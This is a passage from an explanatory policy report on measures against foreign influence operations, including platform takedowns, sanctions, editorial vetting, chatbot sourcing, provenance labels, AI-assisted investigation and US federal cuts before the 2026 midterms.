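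The campaign against Takaichi also continued after platforms reportedly removed almost 200 of its accounts. CNN (2026), citing the security company Recorded Future, reports that another Russian network set up at least 200 fake websites in the roughly ten months after March 2025, or about 20 a month. If each domain cost $10, replacing a month's worth would cost about $200.

Speed matters because, as Colley notes, posts get most of their engagement within a few hours. X suspended the account behind the Talarico video only after more than 850,000 people had viewed it. Platforms can act faster by relying on software, which is good at removing networks of bots but has also removed genuine, lawful posts. Platforms also miss a lot of inauthentic content. Colley cites experiments by the StratCom centre in which they were still failing to find and remove it, despite the European Union's Digital Services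 Act.

Platforms can also leave a post up but show it to fewer people. Facebook claimed in 2018 that this reduced engagement by 80% for posts its fact-checkers had rated false. That is a large reduction with little disruption for most users, but the figure is the company's own, and a fact-checker has to review each post first.

### Seizures, sanctions and prosecutions

Governments can go after the people and companies behind an operation. Before the 2024 US election, the Justice Department seized internet domains that Russian trolls were using. Military hackers at US Cyber Command then secretly targeted the servers and key staff of at least two Russian companies. According to CNN's sources, the trolls kept producing content until election day, although one person briefed on the hacking said it had slowed them down.

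One anonymous source is weak evidence, and the government can't easily know how much the trolls would have produced otherwise. The timing was sensible, though. Persuasion fades within weeks, so disrupting an operation just before a vote does more than disrupting it six months earlier. Colley is more doubtful about a similar attack that took the Internet Research Agency offline during the 2018 US elections. Its effect was so small that it may have conveyed weakness instead of strength.

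There is better data on the European Union's ban on the Russian state broadcaster RT in March 2022. According to Colley, visits to RT's site from search engines fell by 100%, visits from social media by 70%, and total worldwide traffic by 18%. The last figure is much smaller partly because it includes countries where the ban didn't apply. RT then got around the ban with mirror sites, similar-looking domain names and other people's YouTube channels. Colley argues that RT still had to spend time and money on these workarounds.

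Sanctions are less effective when companies don't comply with them. The European Union and Britain have both sanctioned the Russian companies behind Doppelganger. But EU DisinfoLab reported in 2026 that one of them, the Social Design Agency, could still use online intermediaries in Estonia, services in Germany that disguise web traffic, hosting in the Netherlands and advertising services in Ireland. Making a few such suppliers comply with existing sanctions would probably cost less than chasing hundreds of disposable websites, and each supplier may serve many of them.

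The closest case to a lasting loss for an operator is Tenet Media, an American company. A 2024 US indictment alleged that RT had paid it $10 million through shell companies to make videos for Americans while concealing Russia's role. Tenet shut down, and YouTube closed its channel, which had 316,000 subscribers. That works out to about $32 per subscriber, though RT presumably got other things for its money, and viewers may have moved to similar channels. Even so, RT lost far more than an operator loses when a platform removes a ten-cent account.

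All of these measures can backfire. Russia acted against Western news outlets after the restrictions on RT, and governments that remove political content face accusations of censorship. In Taiwan, which has some of the broadest laws against Chinese interference, the opposition KMT accuses the government of hypocrisy for acting against Chinese influence while ignoring American influence. Publicity can also help an operation, and Colley thinks Doppelganger and Spamouflage got far more attention than their audiences justified.

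Colley concludes that disruption can reduce the spread of content and raise operators' costs in the short term, but that its ability to deter them is uncertain. Deterrence is hard to prove because an operator who decides against a campaign seldom explains why. Researchers also prefer measures they can test in a survey, such as fact-checking, so evidence for sanctions and prosecutions is scarce partly because these are hard to study.

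### Editors and chatbots

Editors can stop a fake journalist before anyone reads the article. One email to the University of Bergen could have exposed Dr Manuel Godsin, an analyst with an invented doctorate. The Iranian operation Bogus Bylines placed nearly 100 articles under seven names, so checking each writer once would have been far less work for editors than checking every article.

The checks take staff time because editors don't know in advance which freelancers are fake, so they have to check all of them. An outlet with 200 freelancers that spent 20 minutes on each would need about 67 hours. Small outlets may not have the staff, which could be one reason operators approach them. Strict checks would also make it harder for beginners, and for people who use a pseudonym for their own safety, to get published. An outlet could let pseudonymous writers identify themselves privately to one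 editor.

A model can write dozens more articles in an afternoon, but an operator who loses a persona has to win over each editor again with a new one. OpenAI's figures include only articles that outlets accepted, so they don't show how many fake authors editors already turn away.

Chatbots need a similar check on their sources. Blocking known propaganda sites, the most obvious measure, would probably achieve little by itself. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, blocking every Pravda site would have corrected at most four of the 21 false answers, or 19%. It would also have removed 30 other Pravda citations, some of which may have been in answers that called the claim disinformation.

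The other false answers need a different solution. When a chatbot finds hardly any reliable sources on a new accusation, it could tell the user that nobody has confirmed the accusation. This would have helped on the morning after the Talarico video appeared. The company would need to write the rule only once, and the operator would lose a way to reach people that more accounts can't easily replace.

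The drawback is that people asking about a true accusation would get a cautious answer instead of the news in the first hours of the scandal. That seems acceptable for serious claims about named people just before an election, but chatbots would be less useful if companies applied the rule to all breaking news. A company could measure the trade-off by testing the rule on past accusations, half of them true, and counting how many false ones the chatbot stopped repeating and how many true ones it stopped reporting.

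### Labels and advance warnings

A provenance label shows where a file came from. A camera or an AI image generator attaches a signed record to the file, and a platform can display that record to viewers as a label. The system costs little per image once companies have built it, but it works only if the generator attaches a record, the record survives copying, and viewers notice the label. Suppose 60% of an operation's fakes came from tools that attach records, 30% of those records survived reposting, and 40% of viewers noticed the label. Viewers would then notice a label in only about 7% of views of the operation's fakes.

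An operator can usually remove the provenance record by taking a screenshot or converting the file, and can avoid it entirely by using an open-weight generator. Text copied from a chatbot into a post carries no such record. Provenance records may therefore be more useful for proving that something is genuine. If a broadcaster signs all its videos, a fact-checker can quickly see that an unsigned clip with its logo didn't come from the broadcaster. An obvious use would be against Operation Overload, which imitates news outlets. However, ordinary viewers might wrongly distrust all unsigned videos, including those that witnesses film on old phones.

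Another kind of label tells readers that a claim is false or comes from a foreign influence operation. Colley reports extensive research showing that such labels may reduce how far content spreads. The evidence is also relatively strong for "pre-bunking" or "inoculation", which teaches people about manipulation before they encounter it. Colley gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and notes that few of the studies cover poorer countries and that the programmes tend to be expensive, slow and hard to scale.

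A warning about a specific trick should cost much less than general education if operators reuse their tricks. Storm-1516 often does, and has made similar false accusations of sexual abuse against Tim Walz and James Talarico. Before the 2026 election, officials could have warned voters and journalists to expect a video making this kind of accusation, and anyone who remembered the warning might have hesitated to share it.

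But a warning like this could also harm real victims of abuse, because voters who learn that such accusations are often Russian fakes may dismiss a true one. A good warning would describe details that investigators can check, such as a new account and an accuser nobody can contact, and avoid suggesting that all late accusations are false. Too many warnings could also add to the general distrust that some operators want to create.

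### AI for the defenders

Investigators can use language models to cut their own costs, and cheaper investigations make almost every other measure cheaper. Tseng and colleagues built a team of AI agents that searches social media data for signs of an operation and matches what it finds to DISARM's codes. In each round, an agent picks a technique such as flooding a discussion with posts, predicts what the data would look like if someone had used it, and writes database queries to test the prediction. A run of 15 rounds with Claude Opus 4.5 took about 35 minutes and cost $11.40.

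They tested the system on two operations that had already been investigated: a Chinese campaign on X against the businessman and dissident Guo Wengui, and a Russian bot network that commented on Moldovan Telegram channels before the 2025 election. A finding passed if accounts that fitted it had at least three times the odds of belonging to the operation and the difference was statistically significant.

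| | Chinese campaign on X | Russian campaign on Telegram |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the data | 774 | 30,297 |
| Accounts in the operation | 617 (80%) | 584 (2%) |
| Findings that passed | 8 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| Rounds with at least one passing finding | 5 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The agents found more than 30 suspicious Telegram accounts that the original human investigation had missed, a useful addition to a network of 584 at very low cost. On X, they noticed a burst of accounts created in August 2018. Of these, 97% belonged to the operation, only modestly above the 80% share among all accounts in the data.

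The agents also missed signs that human analysts had used. They did not notice pairs of X accounts that kept reposting the same things within minutes of each other, or Telegram accounts that shared identical links to AI-made videos. More than two-thirds of their findings failed the check.

That failure rate matters because the findings were checked against a list of accounts that investigators had already identified. In a new operation, no such list exists, so a person has to separate the good findings from the bad. If an analyst took 30 minutes to review each of 42 findings, the work would take 21 hours and cost far more than the $11.40 run. AI reduces the cost of generating leads much more than the cost of verifying them. A platform that suspended accounts without this review would save money, but it would wrongly suspend real people.

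### US federal cuts before the 2026 midterms

Many of these measures work better when defenders share information. In 2020, Facebook found the PeaceData network after a tip from the FBI, which had a Foreign Influence Task Force of about 30 people that passed intelligence about foreign operators to Facebook and Twitter. Under the cost test, a team this small is very good value, because a single tip can help a platform find a network it might otherwise have missed.

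Attorney General Pam Bondi dissolved the task force in February 2025. According to CNN, the administration closed or shrank most of the related offices over the following months:

- The State Department formally shut its Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, in April 2025, after Congress had let its funding lapse.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced in August 2025 that it was closing its Foreign Malign Influence Center. Jessica Brandt, who wrote about the Talarico video for the Council on Foreign Relations, is a former director of the centre.
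- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had linked the intelligence agencies with local election offices, paused all its election security work in 2025 and reassigned its election specialists or put them on leave.

In the days before the 2024 election, the intelligence centre used intelligence to warn the public about Russian AI videos on supposed voter fraud. Warnings of this sort are the hardest for private groups to replace.

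The cuts continued in 2026. By August, CISA had lost about a third of its workforce (Landers, 2026, *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*). The White House's budget proposal for 2027 would end CISA's election security programme (Nextgov, 2026, *Federal drawdown of election support ‘destroyed’ ongoing relationships, experts say*). In a survey cited in the Nextgov article, 75% of state and local election officials said their governments hadn't provided enough money or staff to fill the gap. In October, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that federal cooperation with states and industry was weakening.

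The administration accuses the old programmes of censoring Americans and interfering in domestic politics. During Trump's first term, CISA reported false claims about voting to social media platforms at the request of election officials from both parties. The intelligence office called its centre redundant because other teams did some of the same work. The FBI says it still investigates foreign influence, and CISA says it still gives election offices some cybersecurity services. But three state election officials told NOTUS that CISA had stopped providing election-focused support (*States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*).

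It isn't clear how many operations got further because of the cuts. Private researchers identified the likely source of the Talarico video without these offices. An early official alert might have helped journalists and chatbot companies on the first day, when the video got most of its views, but only if the intelligence agencies had known about the video in time.

The Brennan Center wants the government to put resources back into tracking these campaigns and alerting platforms. It also wants technology companies to publish regular reports on the operations they find. Companies can share account names, domains and hashtags with one another, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but they can't intercept a foreign agency's communications or charge anyone with a crime.
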